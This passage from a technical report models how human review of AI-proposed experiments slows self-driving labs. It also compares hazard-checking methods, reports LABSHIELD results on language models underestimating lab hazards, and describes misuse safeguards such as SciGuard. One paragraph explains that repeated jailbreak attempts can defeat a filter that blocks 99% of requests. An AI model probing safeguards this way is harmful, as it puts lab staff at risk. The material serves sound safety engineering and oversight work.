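| 45.6 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

All four workloads are within the reviewer's capacity, yet the longest wait is nearly 50 times the shortest. Once ρ reaches 1, the queue grows without limit. Reviewing all 200 proposals would put ρ above 4.

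Waiting times depend as much on how widely task lengths vary as on the total workload. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, checking AI drafts takes less of people's time on average than doing the work by hand, but it leads to longer queues at low and moderate workloads because the few errors that reviewers miss take a long time to repair later. The example laboratory carries out about 0.76 bad runs a day. If each one takes the reviewer two hours to sort out, the daily workload grows by about an hour and a half, and the average wait for an approval rises from 4 minutes to about 27.

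Congestion also changes what a sensible reviewer checks. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer examines a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the loss from a missed error, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue. A busier queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread. In a numerical example, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. This result comes from theory, not from observing reviewers, but the reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculation where one review displaces another. A laboratory that does not want its hazard threshold to rise on busy days has to set that threshold independently of the queue.

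### Nights and weekends

If proposals arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewer works eight hours a day, two-thirds of the flagged proposals arrive outside the shift and wait an average of eight hours for it to begin. About nine will have accumulated by morning, and clearing them takes the reviewer another hour and a half. The average wait across all flagged proposals is nearly six hours, compared with four minutes if they all arrive during the shift.

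If no one reviews proposals at weekends, the average wait rises to about 15 hours, excluding any backlog, mostly because of proposals that arrive between Friday evening and Monday morning. Review capacity falls to an average of 34 proposals a day, so review starts to limit throughput at an escalation rate of 17% instead of 24%.

Quicker reviews would hardly shorten these waits, since nearly all of the time passes before anyone opens the proposal. But if runs are independent, the waits reduce throughput only slightly. The machines can work through the 93% of proposals that need no review, and a flagged experiment runs a day later.

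### When each result determines the next proposal

When each experiment depends on the previous result, the machines are idle while a proposal waits for approval. If a run takes time t, an approval takes time D, and a fraction f of experiments goes to review, the average cycle lasts t + fD.

With t = 1 hour, D = 8 hours and f = 6.7%, the average cycle lasts 1.54 hours, so the laboratory keeps 65% of its unreviewed speed. Under universal review each cycle lasts nine hours and it keeps 11%. In runs per day, the three policies allow 24 with no review, 15.6 with selective review and 2.7 with universal review. Selective review recovers 61% of the gap, although the same rule recovered all of it for independent runs. The general formula for recovered throughput in a sequential loop is

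(1 − f)/(1 + fD/t).

False alarms slow this kind of laboratory considerably. If the rule flagged only the bad proposals it correctly catches, which are 1.8% of all proposals, the loop would run at 87% of full speed instead of 65%. The stricter rule, which flags 16.6% of proposals, would slow the loop to 43% of full speed.

The cost of a review should also include the delay. The earlier $60 figure included $30 for idle equipment. If $30 covers one idle hour, an eight-hour wait raises the cost to $270, and the expected-cost threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 1.3% to 6%. A sequential laboratory that cares only about money should therefore escalate fewer experiments than one with independent runs.

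A fixed eight-hour delay is pessimistic for a laboratory with someone on duty during the day, where a flagged proposal might wait only ten minutes. Under universal review, an hourly loop could then complete about seven runs a day, almost entirely during the shift. Under selective review, it would run almost without interruption during the day and continue until the first flag of the night. It has a one in three chance of getting through all 16 hours without a flag and completes about nine runs overnight on average, which brings the daily total to about 17. Both policies do better than the simple formula predicts, but selective review still recovers about 60% of the gap because both benefit from the reviewer's presence.

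The loss also depends on how long a run takes. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a paper on a system that automates computer-based research, asserts that approval at every step eliminates the efficiency gains of automation. That is nearly true for an hourly loop with an eight-hour delay. If each run takes 24 hours, a loop with the same delay keeps 75% of full speed under universal approval and 98% under selective review, so selective review recovers much less.

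### Holding a batch or holding one item

Laboratories often run experiments in batches. *Choosing a Suitable Acquisition Function for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that in many real experiments a small batch, usually of ten or fewer, costs only slightly more than a single sample.

With a 6.7% escalation rate, the chance that a batch of ten contains no flagged proposal is 0.933¹⁰, or almost exactly 50%. If one flag holds up the whole batch, half the batches wait eight hours. The average cycle then lasts five hours instead of one, so the laboratory runs at 20% of the speed it would have without review. Universal review would reduce that to 11%, so selective review recovers only 10% of the throughput lost to universal review.

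This calculation treats flags as independent. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that choosing the ten individually highest-ranked conditions can produce a cluster of near-duplicates. Near-duplicates tend to trip the same trigger, which concentrates flags in fewer batches and leaves more batches free of them. In the extreme case where flags fill whole batches, only 6.7% of batches wait and speed returns to 65%. Spreading the experiments out, the usual remedy for redundant batches, also spreads the flags across more batches.

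The lab can instead hold only the flagged experiment. The other nine go ahead, and the software fills the empty place with its next choice or with an experiment that a reviewer has since approved. Speed stays close to 100%, and the reviewer sees about 16 proposals a day, well within capacity. Some flags should still stop the whole batch, for example when every sample uses a bottle that may be mislabelled, or when the flagged experiment is the control needed to interpret the others.

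A sample may also deteriorate while it waits for review. *Late but Valuable* (2026) points out that a laboratory process continues while an AI model is reasoning, so the laboratory needs a preset action to take if the answer is late. It also needs one in case a human reviewer answers late. For a half-finished reaction, the preset action might be to cool or discard the mixture, and someone has to choose it before the hold begins.

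A laboratory that cannot separate the items in a batch may do better without batches. In *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, Slautin and Kalinin (2026) simulated a search through alloys of three elements, with software choosing either one composition at a time or a batch of 15 along a line. Choosing one at a time was more efficient unless batching cut the time per composition to below roughly 60–70% of what it took individually.

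Review delays change the comparison between batches and single samples. If ten samples run side by side in an hour and a single flag holds up the whole batch, an average delay of four hours brings the total to five hours, or half an hour per sample. That is about a third of the 1.54 hours per sample in the sequential loop, so batches are better. If the machine has to process the ten samples one after another, the batch takes 14 hours including the delay, or 1.4 hours per sample. The saving is then only 9%, and running one sample at a time is better. The cut-off is a rough guide, because the simulated software was mapping the whole range of alloys, not looking for the best one.

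### The cost of late results to the optimiser

The disadvantage of keeping the machines busy is that the software has to choose new experiments without the result of the one on hold. In a batch laboratory with an hourly cycle, about 80 other runs take place during an eight-hour hold.

Most self-driving laboratories that search for an optimum use some form of Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next experiment by weighing how good the predicted result is against how uncertain the prediction is. Theorists measure how well these methods perform by regret, the total amount by which the results fall short of the best possible ones.

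Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, studied software that starts new experiments while earlier results are still outstanding. They proved that average regret per run still shrinks towards zero as the campaign goes on. Vakili, Bernacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Feedback in Kernel Bandits*, improved the guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, total regret after T runs is at most

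√(ΓT) + E[τ]

where Γ is the most that T results could reveal about the quantity of interest and E[τ] is the average delay. In the earlier guarantee the delay was multiplied by Γ, which grows during a campaign. In the newer one it is a fixed addition. If an hourly loop holds 6.7% of its experiments for eight hours and fills the gaps with others, the average delay is about half a run. The omitted constants prevent anyone from converting this into a number of wasted experiments, but the penalty does not accumulate as the campaign lengthens.

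Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, found that ordinary selection rules matched or outperformed methods designed to cope with pending experiments, on both artificial and real optimisation problems. Contrary to what developers had assumed, the ordinary rules rarely proposed a pending experiment again, or one very close to it, because each new result changes the model before the next choice. Methods that steered the software away from pending experiments could make it spend too long exploring poor regions.

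These findings favour holding only the flagged item, but they concern experiments that are late because they take longer to run. Review with a novelty trigger instead delays the experiments whose results the model predicts with least certainty, and predictions for similar experiments stay uncertain until a result arrives. The software may then keep proposing similar experiments, which the trigger will also flag. A rejected experiment never produces a result, so the software may propose it again unless the laboratory records the rejection in a form the software can use. Steering the software away from held experiments might therefore be worthwhile, even though it did not help in Riegler and colleagues' tests.

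Experiments with batch sizes give some idea of how much out-of-date information reduces efficiency, because the software learns nothing while a batch is running. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that larger batches generally needed more evaluations to reach a good answer. *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) used simulations to design very short X-ray pulses, and batches of one, four and eight gave similar results for similar numbers of simulations. The effect evidently varies with the problem. In both cases the software lacked the results of a whole batch, whereas a laboratory that holds single experiments for review lacks only about one result in 15.

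### Published estimates of time lost to waiting for people

No laboratory appears to have measured recovered throughput directly, which would require comparable campaigns with universal review, selective review and no review. Liu and colleagues' agent in Toronto worked for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher, but they say they have not tested a campaign that pauses for human review when a preset condition is met. The published figures can replace only some of the model's assumptions.

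The assumed one-hour run is realistic for some laboratories. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran chemistry campaigns overnight, with roughly one measurement an hour. Others are faster. ScatterLab, the nanoparticle laboratory in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), completes a cycle in about 17 minutes, including nine for the robot's synthesis and two for choosing the next experiment. With the same escalation rate and an eight-hour delay, a 17-minute loop would keep only 35% of its speed.

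The best-known estimate of the delay caused by waiting for a researcher comes from computational research. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022) compared manual and automated searches for catalysts using quantum-mechanical simulations. In the manual version, a job that finishes or fails at night stays untouched until a researcher notices. They assumed average waits of one hour during the working day, three in the evening, five overnight and 24 at weekends, then simulated a million jobs and found an average wait of about nine hours.

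That is close to the eight hours assumed above, but it is based on assumptions about researchers' habits, not measurements of them. Weekends account for three-quarters of it. If researchers checked their jobs at weekends as they do on weekdays, the average would fall to about three hours. Kavalsky and colleagues' overall estimate of a tenfold acceleration also includes faster calculations and a more efficient search, so it does not isolate the delay caused by approval. They called for more data on how long research tasks take.

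*Uncovering Bottlenecks and Optimizing Scientific Lab Workflows with Cycle Time Reduction Agents* (2025) reports that, in records from real laboratory work, completed jobs started an average of 145 minutes after they were created. The software that analysed the records listed poor scheduling, unavailable equipment and staff delays as possible causes but did not separate them, so 145 minutes is an upper limit on the average delay due to people.

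The table applies these delays to an hourly sequential loop with a 6.7% escalation rate. The last row is a hypothetical case in which an on-call reviewer responds within half an hour.

| Delay | Speed with selective review | Speed with universal review | Recovered throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 hours (Kavalsky and colleagues) | 62% | 10% | 58% |
| 8 hours (assumed above) | 65% | 11% | 61% |
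| 2.4 hours (all of the 145 minutes) | 86% | 29% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (on call) | 97% | 67% | 90% |

Some laboratories already have people on call for breakdowns. When a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the robots overnight at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a graduate student receives an alert and can log in from bed to look through the cameras and try to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The same student could approve flagged proposals. An hourly loop would produce about one flagged proposal a night. The example laboratory with 200 independent proposals a day would produce nine a night, but it would gain almost nothing from waking someone to review them.

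Breakdowns also slow a laboratory that has no review. *Late but Valuable* cites an autonomous materials laboratory where up to 22% of tasks of one type raised an exception. Software can handle some of these exceptions. If 5% of runs in the hourly loop stopped and waited eight hours for a person, the average cycle would take 1.4 hours even without review. With selective review, the loop would then run at 72% of the unreviewed speed instead of 65%.

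ScatterLab almost entirely avoids waiting for people. After each experiment, an operator has ten seconds to mark the run as failed, and if nobody responds, the system records it as completed. This adds about 1% to the cycle time. The default works for checking data quality because someone can correct the record later. If it were used to review hazardous runs before they started, it would approve every flagged proposal at night, when nobody is there to respond.

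In other laboratories, review would not be the bottleneck. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that tests battery solvents in an oxygen-free chamber. Its two instruments could process 768 samples a week, or about 110 a day, but staff had to obtain and prepare about 150 chemicals by hand, and sourcing them ultimately limited throughput. Even at 110 samples a day, a reviewer who could check 48 a day would not hold up the work until the escalation rate passed 44%. A week's samples would also fit on two 384-well plates, so a reviewer who approved whole plates would make two decisions a week.

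*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that experiments in cloud laboratories often wait for an instrument, which makes each cycle longer than the machine's running time. Review can take place during that wait if a flagged proposal keeps its place in the queue. An eight-hour approval would then add only two hours to a six-hour wait for the instrument.

To measure how much machine time it loses to review, a laboratory would need to record these overlapping waits separately. *ComputeWise* (2026), a study of wasted processor time, distinguishes between processors that a job has reserved, processors that are working and processors that are idle because an AI agent has not yet decided what to do. In one 104-hour campaign that it cites, jobs held the processors for 93% of the available hours and measured utilisation was about 75%, but the processors spent less than 1% of the hours waiting for the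 agent. Attributing all the idle time to the agent would have overestimated its delays many times over. For the same reason, a laboratory should count an hour as lost to review only if a machine was idle, a proposal for it was awaiting approval and no other approved run was ready to start.

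## Tests of software that flags hazardous experiments

The example laboratory's escalation rule flags 90% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. Whether real software can match those invented figures depends on what triggers the review. A laboratory can check cost almost perfectly, because it knows the price of its reagents and instrument hours. Hazard is harder to check, because the software has to anticipate an accident. It can look up the materials in a list of known dangers, predict their properties, or have a language model assess the protocol.

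### Looking up known hazards

Some look-up tools check one substance at a time. OSU NLP Group's *Safety Check*, which AI agents can call, accepts a chemical's name or a text string that encodes its structure. A tool like this can recognise a controlled or highly toxic substance, but it would check bleach and an acid separately, so it could not warn that they release chlorine when mixed.

Catching that reaction requires a list of dangerous reagent combinations. The Pistoia Alliance and CAS, two not-for-profit organisations, maintain an open-access list built partly from chemists' incident reports. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, set out to extend the list by searching public chemical data for other dangerous combinations of two or more reagents.

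A laboratory with 50 reagents has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three to cover. An empty entry for a combination may mean that it is harmless, or only that nobody has reported a hazard. Stuart (2023) points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that laboratory work is often novel, and that the literature chemists use to develop procedures describes the risks poorly.

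A laboratory therefore has to decide how its software handles gaps in the list. Treating every gap as dangerous sends most new chemistry to review, while treating every gap as safe lets a newly made compound through unexamined, however unstable it is. One compromise is to treat a gap as safe only when the laboratory has already run the same combination without trouble at a similar scale and temperature.

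*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that uses such a list in an automated laboratory. VERID keeps a table of incompatible chemicals, along with limits on container volume, stirring speed and the clearance around moving parts. Before each run, it simulates the whole procedure in a digital model of the laboratory and rejects the procedure if any step breaks one of these rules.

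### Predicting toxicity and heat

Software can estimate the hazard of a compound that is not on any list. Such estimates are often needed because, according to Texas A&M, only a fraction of the chemicals that people encounter in daily life have gone through full safety testing. One method is read-across, which infers a substance's hazard from tested substances with similar structures. *O-QT assistant* (2026) describes language-model agents that operate a standard read-across toolbox from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and write up the results. Edison Scientific's commercial agent, *Molecules*, can look up a substance's official hazard classes and calculate how much energy a reaction would give off.

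The energy calculation can catch a proposal that passes a simple temperature limit. If no heat escapes, a reaction warms its mixture by

ΔT = n × q / (m × h)

where n is the amount of material that reacts, q the heat released per mole, m the mass of the mixture and h its heat capacity per gram. Suppose 0.1 moles react in 100 grams of solvent, releasing 100 kilojoules per mole, and each gram takes 2 joules to warm by one degree. The mixture warms by 50 degrees. A reaction that starts at 170 °C is within the dye laboratory's 200 °C cap, but it could heat itself to 220 °C, so the software should hold or refuse it.

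The same calculation would miss a side reaction that releases more heat than the intended one, because it covers only the reaction that somebody entered.

Predictions are more useful when they come with a measure of their reliability, as they do in the Texas A&M toxicity tool. Suppose software predicts that a reaction will reach 180 °C, give or take 30 degrees, and the limit for running without review is between 180 and 210 °C. A rule that used the central estimate would let the reaction run, while one that used the upper end would hold it. Predictions for unfamiliar materials tend to have wider margins of error, so the more cautious rule would flag more of them, and the hazard trigger would partly serve as a novelty trigger.

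### Giving the protocol to a language model

A language model can assess instructions that no list or formula covers. For example, the pressure from heating water in a sealed vial could burst the glass, even though water appears on no list of dangerous substances and nothing in the vial reacts. A capable model could recognise the problem from the words "sealed" and "heat" in the protocol.

A check that relies only on the written procedure would miss a danger the text leaves out, such as a clear glass beaker left in the path of the robot's arm. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs*, an essay on assessing these labs, warns that harmless-looking procedures can fail because the software has too little information about the hardware. For example, robotic arms can have trouble identifying transparent glassware.

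A laboratory can use all three methods and send a proposal to human review if any of them flags it. If each method missed 20% of hazardous proposals and their errors were independent, the combination would miss 0.8%. If each also flagged 5% of safe proposals, the combination would flag about 14% of them, or 28 a day in the example laboratory, which one reviewer could manage.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A newly made compound may be missing from the lists, unlike anything in the predictor's data and absent from the language model's training text, so all three methods would fail on the same proposal. A separate novelty trigger gives some protection because it can flag a proposal as unfamiliar without identifying the danger.

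### When safe steps are hazardous together

Suppose a robot adds 60 millilitres of liquid to a 100-millilitre container, and a later run adds 60 more. Each addition is below the limit, but together they overflow the container. Similarly, one run may discard an acid into a shared waste bottle and the next may discard bleach, though neither protocol mentions the other chemical.

A check that examines each step or run in isolation cannot detect these hazards. King gave a similar warning about sequences of permitted operations. The software has to track what every container holds and check each new step against those contents. VERID's simulation tracks the contents of individual wells partly for this reason. If someone tops up a bottle by hand without recording it, every later check becomes less reliable.

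*LabBuilder* (2026), a system that designs three-dimensional laboratory layouts, scores how far each flammable reagent is from each heat source. A pair scores 1 if the two are at least the required distance apart and 0 if they are closer than a lower cut-off. Between those distances, the score is the actual distance divided by the required one. If the required distance were one metre and the cut-off half a metre, a bottle 80 centimetres from a hot plate would score 0.8.

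*LabBuilder* then averages the three worst pairs instead of all of them. Suppose a room has 20 pairs, of which 19 are well separated and score 100%, while one scores zero. The average of all the pairs is 95%, but the average of the worst three is 67%. This is a sensible compromise for comparing layouts, but an escalation rule should use the single worst pair, because one bottle beside one hot plate is enough to start a fire.

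### How language models did on LABSHIELD

Most early tests of AI and laboratory safety consisted of written questions. LabSafety Bench (2024), one of the larger collections, has 3,128 items that include pictures as well as text. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison which reports that LabSafety Bench does not put the model in charge of a robot or test whether it refuses an unsafe instruction. The paper's own benchmark does both, so it comes closer to what an escalation rule needs.

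To build it, they used cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists to record scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They wrote 164 tasks, from single movements to procedures that cross the laboratory, and gave each one a safety level. The robot may carry out harmless tasks alone. It should check or correct its own work on low-risk tasks, stop and alert a person when hazards are moderate, and refuse when they are severe. These levels closely match the tiers of run, hold and refuse, with an extra level for work the software should double-check itself.

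Sun and colleagues tested each of the 33 models (the categories in the abstract add up to 32) with multiple-choice questions and an open-ended test. The open-ended test asked the model to name the unsafe factors in a scene, explain the hazard and write a safe plan. Sun and colleagues averaged ten measures from this test into a safety score.

The reported average drop between the two tests is 32.0%, but the main results, which cover 26 models, show that this figure is in percentage points. The models' average score fell from 70.8 on the multiple-choice questions to 38.8 on the open test, a relative fall of 45%. Trained people's scores fell only from 92.0 to 87.3.

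Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, but in the open test it loses points for every factor it omits or wrongly adds. Two models also scored almost nothing for planning, and without them the average drop is 30 points. But people's scores fell by less than five points on the same tests with the same scoring, so most of the gap reflects a real weakness in the models.

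| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Unsafe factors found | Named factors that were correct | High-risk tasks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 84.8% | 89.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 67.5% | 44.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 75.2% | 42.5 | 29.9% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 54.9% | 42.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 33.1% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
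| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 70.4% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 45.7% |
| HunYuan-Vision | 62.3% | 25.1 | 20.2% | 25.8% | 100% |

A laboratory should not choose a hazard checker by its multiple-choice score. OpenAI's o3 had the best such score of any model tested but underestimated the risk of nearly half the high-risk tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores were almost ten points apart.

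Sun and colleagues conclude that models that reason step by step before answering underestimate hazards less often. Their results for the Qwen family support this. The reasoning version of the smallest Qwen model underestimated 37.1% of high-risk tasks, compared with 72.9% for the version without reasoning. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, underestimated more high-risk tasks than the older GPT-4o, which does not.

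The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and laboratories already use later ones. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran the Toronto agent on Claude Opus 5 in simulated campaigns to test how it chose measurements. Later models may well do better, but the OpenAI results are a reason to test each one on hazardous tasks before trusting it with them.

### Converting the scores into missed cases and false alarms

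The closest figure in *LABSHIELD* to a missed-case rate is the share of high-risk tasks whose hazard the model underestimated. The two are not identical, because some underestimated hazards would still be flagged. If a model rated a severe hazard as moderate, for instance, the robot would still stop and alert someone.

With this caveat, the best model missed 23% of hazards and trained people missed 5.5%. Suppose one in every 1,000 proposals in the example laboratory is seriously hazardous, or one every five days at 200 proposals a day. At these miss rates, the model would miss one about every three weeks, and trained people about every three months. The human miss rate also makes the earlier assumption that reviewers catch 90% of bad runs seem reasonable, at least for alert reviewers without a long queue.

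The comparison between models is less certain, because a different set of tasks could reverse their order. The percentages are consistent with about 70 high-risk tasks, of which Gemini 3 Pro probably missed 16 and GPT-5.2 probably missed 23. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates are roughly 15% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% to 44% for GPT-5.2.

A bigger gap is that the main results do not include how often each model rated a harmless task as dangerous. A model that rated every task as dangerous would never underestimate a hazard and would get a perfect score on the high-risk tasks, but in a laboratory it would send everything to review. Nobody can calculate how much throughput a checker would save without knowing both how often it underestimates hazards and how often it raises false alarms.

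Only 42% of the unsafe factors that GPT-5.2 named were on the human annotators' list, which suggests that reviewers would spend time on unfounded concerns. This figure is not a false-alarm rate, because a model can correctly flag a dangerous scene and also mention harmless details.

Reviewers may also receive the wrong reason for a flag. The Qwen3 reasoning model in the table found only 30% of the unsafe factors but underestimated the risk of only 26% of high-risk tasks, so it often rated a task as dangerous without identifying the cause. That may be good enough for deciding whether to hold a proposal, but a reviewer who checks only the stated concern could find it groundless and approve the run.

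The mix of tasks in a benchmark makes a checker's flags look more reliable than they would be in a laboratory. About 43% of the tasks in *LABSHIELD* carry high risk. A checker that caught 77% of those and flagged 10% of the rest would flag 54 hazardous tasks and about nine others, so 85% of its flags would be correct. In a laboratory where one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, the same checker would flag about eight hazardous proposals in every 10,000 and nearly 1,000 safe ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct because, as in the example laboratory, safe proposals far outnumber hazardous ones.

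Developers need a second test set of routine proposals to measure how often the checker raises a false alarm. They could take a few thousand from a laboratory's own records, which requires no dangerous experiments. The hazardous test set can stay small and varied as long as they report its results separately.

*LABSHIELD* also suggests that laboratories may not be able to rely on one language model to approve another's plans. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each plan was workable and safe, and separately measured how many plans matched those of human experts. GPT-5.2's plans scored 86.6% with the AI judge, but only 50.0% matched the experts'. For people, the two figures were 88.4% and 85.4%. Some of the gap arises because a plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, but Sun and colleagues think the AI judge was also too lenient and overlooked subtle safety violations.

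Some improvements are easy to make. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions to two of the models, safety performance fell substantially, so a laboratory should include its own rules whenever it asks a model to assess a plan. Sharper images helped the models recognise hazard symbols and transparent glassware. Cameras on the robot's wrists gave more useful detail for assessing hazards than distant ones, but using all the cameras together worked best.

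### Accidents and misuse

Misuse differs from the accidents discussed so far because someone intends the harm, for example by trying to get a laboratory to make a toxin. *Molecular LLM Agents (2026)* links misuse to users' varied intentions, but describes the most serious problems as those that arise when an agent gains control of automated equipment. Its criteria for judging risk are close to King's, but also include the substances the agent can access.

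A proposal can carry one kind of risk without the other. An authorised study of a toxic compound has a legitimate purpose but could injure the person who empties the waste. A small batch of a controlled drug may be easy to make safely, but the laboratory may have no right to make it. Software that gives both kinds of risk a single score would confuse reviewers. The two risks may also need different reviewers, because a chemist can judge a cooling problem, while questions about permits and customers belong with a compliance officer.

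*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) introduced SciGuard, a safeguard against misuse that sits between the user and a chemistry model. According to Nanowerk (2025), SciGuard analyses the user's intent and checks guidelines, chemical safety databases and regulations before deciding whether to let the answer through. It blocks a request for a way to make a banned compound but is meant to leave ordinary scientific questions alone. ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent, has a simpler tool that reviews users' requests for hazardous products, according to *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024).

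SciGuard's developers also built SciMT, a set of tests covering potential misuse, scientific understanding, legal compliance and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). They describe SciGuard's performance against jailbreaks as strong, but say that coping with more sophisticated attacks is an unsolved problem and that SciMT does not cover every type of chemical risk.

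Even a precise score on such a test would predict future performance less reliably than a score for accidents. A miss rate measured on typical accidents should hold for similar ones in future, because reactions do not adapt to the check, but people who want to misuse a laboratory can learn from refusals and try again. If a check blocked 99% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A laboratory should therefore reject each harmful request and also treat repeated refusals as a reason to suspend the account.

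Checks for misuse and checks for accident risk also belong at different times. SciGuard checks users' requests for harmful intent, but once a campaign is under way, software proposes each experiment to meet a numerical goal, so there is no new intent to examine. A laboratory could check the customer, the goal and the permitted materials before the campaign, then check each proposal for accident risk. DNA synthesis companies already screen orders for misuse, under conditions closer to those of the check before a campaign.

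Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang and colleagues described in a June 2026 preprint, so that the agent could assess the risk of accidents before a researcher approves the limits of a campaign in Toronto. The assessment would have to cover everything the limits allow. If a campaign permits temperatures from 20 to 180 °C and six reagents in any proportion, the assessment has to find the most dangerous combination in that range, even if the software is unlikely to choose it. Otherwise the laboratory still needs to check each proposal.

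The Toronto system's current checks control access to the instrument but do not assess chemical hazards. In the main physical campaign, the agent made 465 requests to its software tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 (2.6%). The reasons included attempts to queue a sample that was already queued, repeated identical requests and conflicts with another session using the instrument. The agent adjusted its approach after each refusal. These results are evidence that the checks can keep an agent within operational rules, but the low refusal rate does not show that the chemistry was safe.

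### Watching a run after it starts

Software can also look for danger during an experiment. *Chemist Eye* (2025) describes a network of stations with colour, depth and infrared cameras in a laboratory where three mobile robots work. A vision-language model analyses the images, and people can follow events on a live map.

One experiment tested whether such models, without special training for the task, could detect whether a worker was wearing protective equipment. The developers recorded a person with and without the equipment and replayed the videos to the system, which avoided putting anyone at risk. The test measured accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, which does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms. With equal numbers of protected and unprotected workers, a system with 90% accuracy might miss one in five unprotected workers and raise no false alarms, or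 it might catch every unprotected worker and wrongly flag one in five protected workers.

A monitor like this can detect hazards that a check before the run cannot, such as a fire or a person entering the robot's area without goggles. It can also reduce how much review is worthwhile. If it could stop bad runs early enough to prevent 80% of a $5,000 loss, the loss would fall to $1,000 and the expected-cost threshold for review would rise from 1.3% to 6.7%.

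Camera monitoring justifies a looser review threshold only for failures that develop slowly enough to interrupt. If a chamber drifts out of range over several days, there is time for the monitor to raise an alarm and for someone to respond. A chlorine release happens too fast for that, so the laboratory should set its review threshold for that hazard as if it had no cameras.

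## Experiments on referring costly or unusual runs to a scientist

The software needs a novelty score to hold unfamiliar experiments for review, because nobody can list them all the way a laboratory can list dangerous mixtures. For expensive experiments, it can run a cheaper test first and bring in a scientist only if the result is promising.

### Three measures of novelty

The simplest measure is the distance between a proposal and the most similar past experiment. For molecules, chemists often use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. In *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025) scored each candidate's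 diversity as one minus its average similarity to the other candidates.

Predictive variance usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested experiment a predicted result and a spread of plausible results around it. The spread widens as an experiment's settings move away from those already tested, and it widens faster for settings where the model has learned that results change quickly.

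Software can also train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. McDonald and colleagues trained five models for each of three properties, including toxicity, and used the variance among the five predictions to measure uncertainty. They used these uncertainty scores to design and choose molecules, not to decide which ones a person should review.

The three measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the dye laboratory has run a reaction at 40 to 80 °C, stirring speeds of 200 to 400 revolutions per minute (rpm) and a pH of 4 to 7. It now considers three proposals, each changing one setting. The distance in the table is the gap to the nearest past run, divided by the range already tested.

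| Proposal | Distance | Predictive variance | Disagreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir at 1,000 rpm | 3.0 | Low | Low |
| Raise the pH to 7.5 | 0.17 | High | Low |
| Heat to 75 °C | 0.13 | Low | High |

Stirring speed has never affected the yield, so the Gaussian process predicts much the same result at 1,000 rpm as at 400, and the other models' predictions don't depend on it either. Small changes in pH have had large effects, so the Gaussian process gives uncertain predictions even half a unit beyond the data. But if the other models are decision trees, they all predict the pH 7 yield for anything above pH 7, so their predictions agree.

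The yield at 75 °C is hard to predict because it dropped suddenly from 80% at 70 °C to 10% at 80 °C, and the models place the drop at different temperatures. A standard Gaussian process assumes that the yield is equally smooth across the whole range. Because most of the temperature record is smooth, the Gaussian process underestimates the uncertainty near the drop.

A laboratory that relied on predictive variance would let the fast stirring go ahead, even though it might splash hot solvent, because the model predicts yield and has no information about splashing. Distance is cruder, but it can flag a proposal whose danger nobody has modelled, so a novelty trigger meant to prevent accidents should include it.

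### Do high scores predict bad runs?

A novelty trigger is useful only if the runs it flags go wrong more often than the others. Yu and colleagues' river-temperature program offers some support for this from outside the laboratory. It made far more errors at the ten new stations, where the distance check flagged every day, than in its main test, so distance did indicate a loss of accuracy. But at the station with the fewest errors, about two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, and because the check flagged every day, it could not help anyone choose which days to review.

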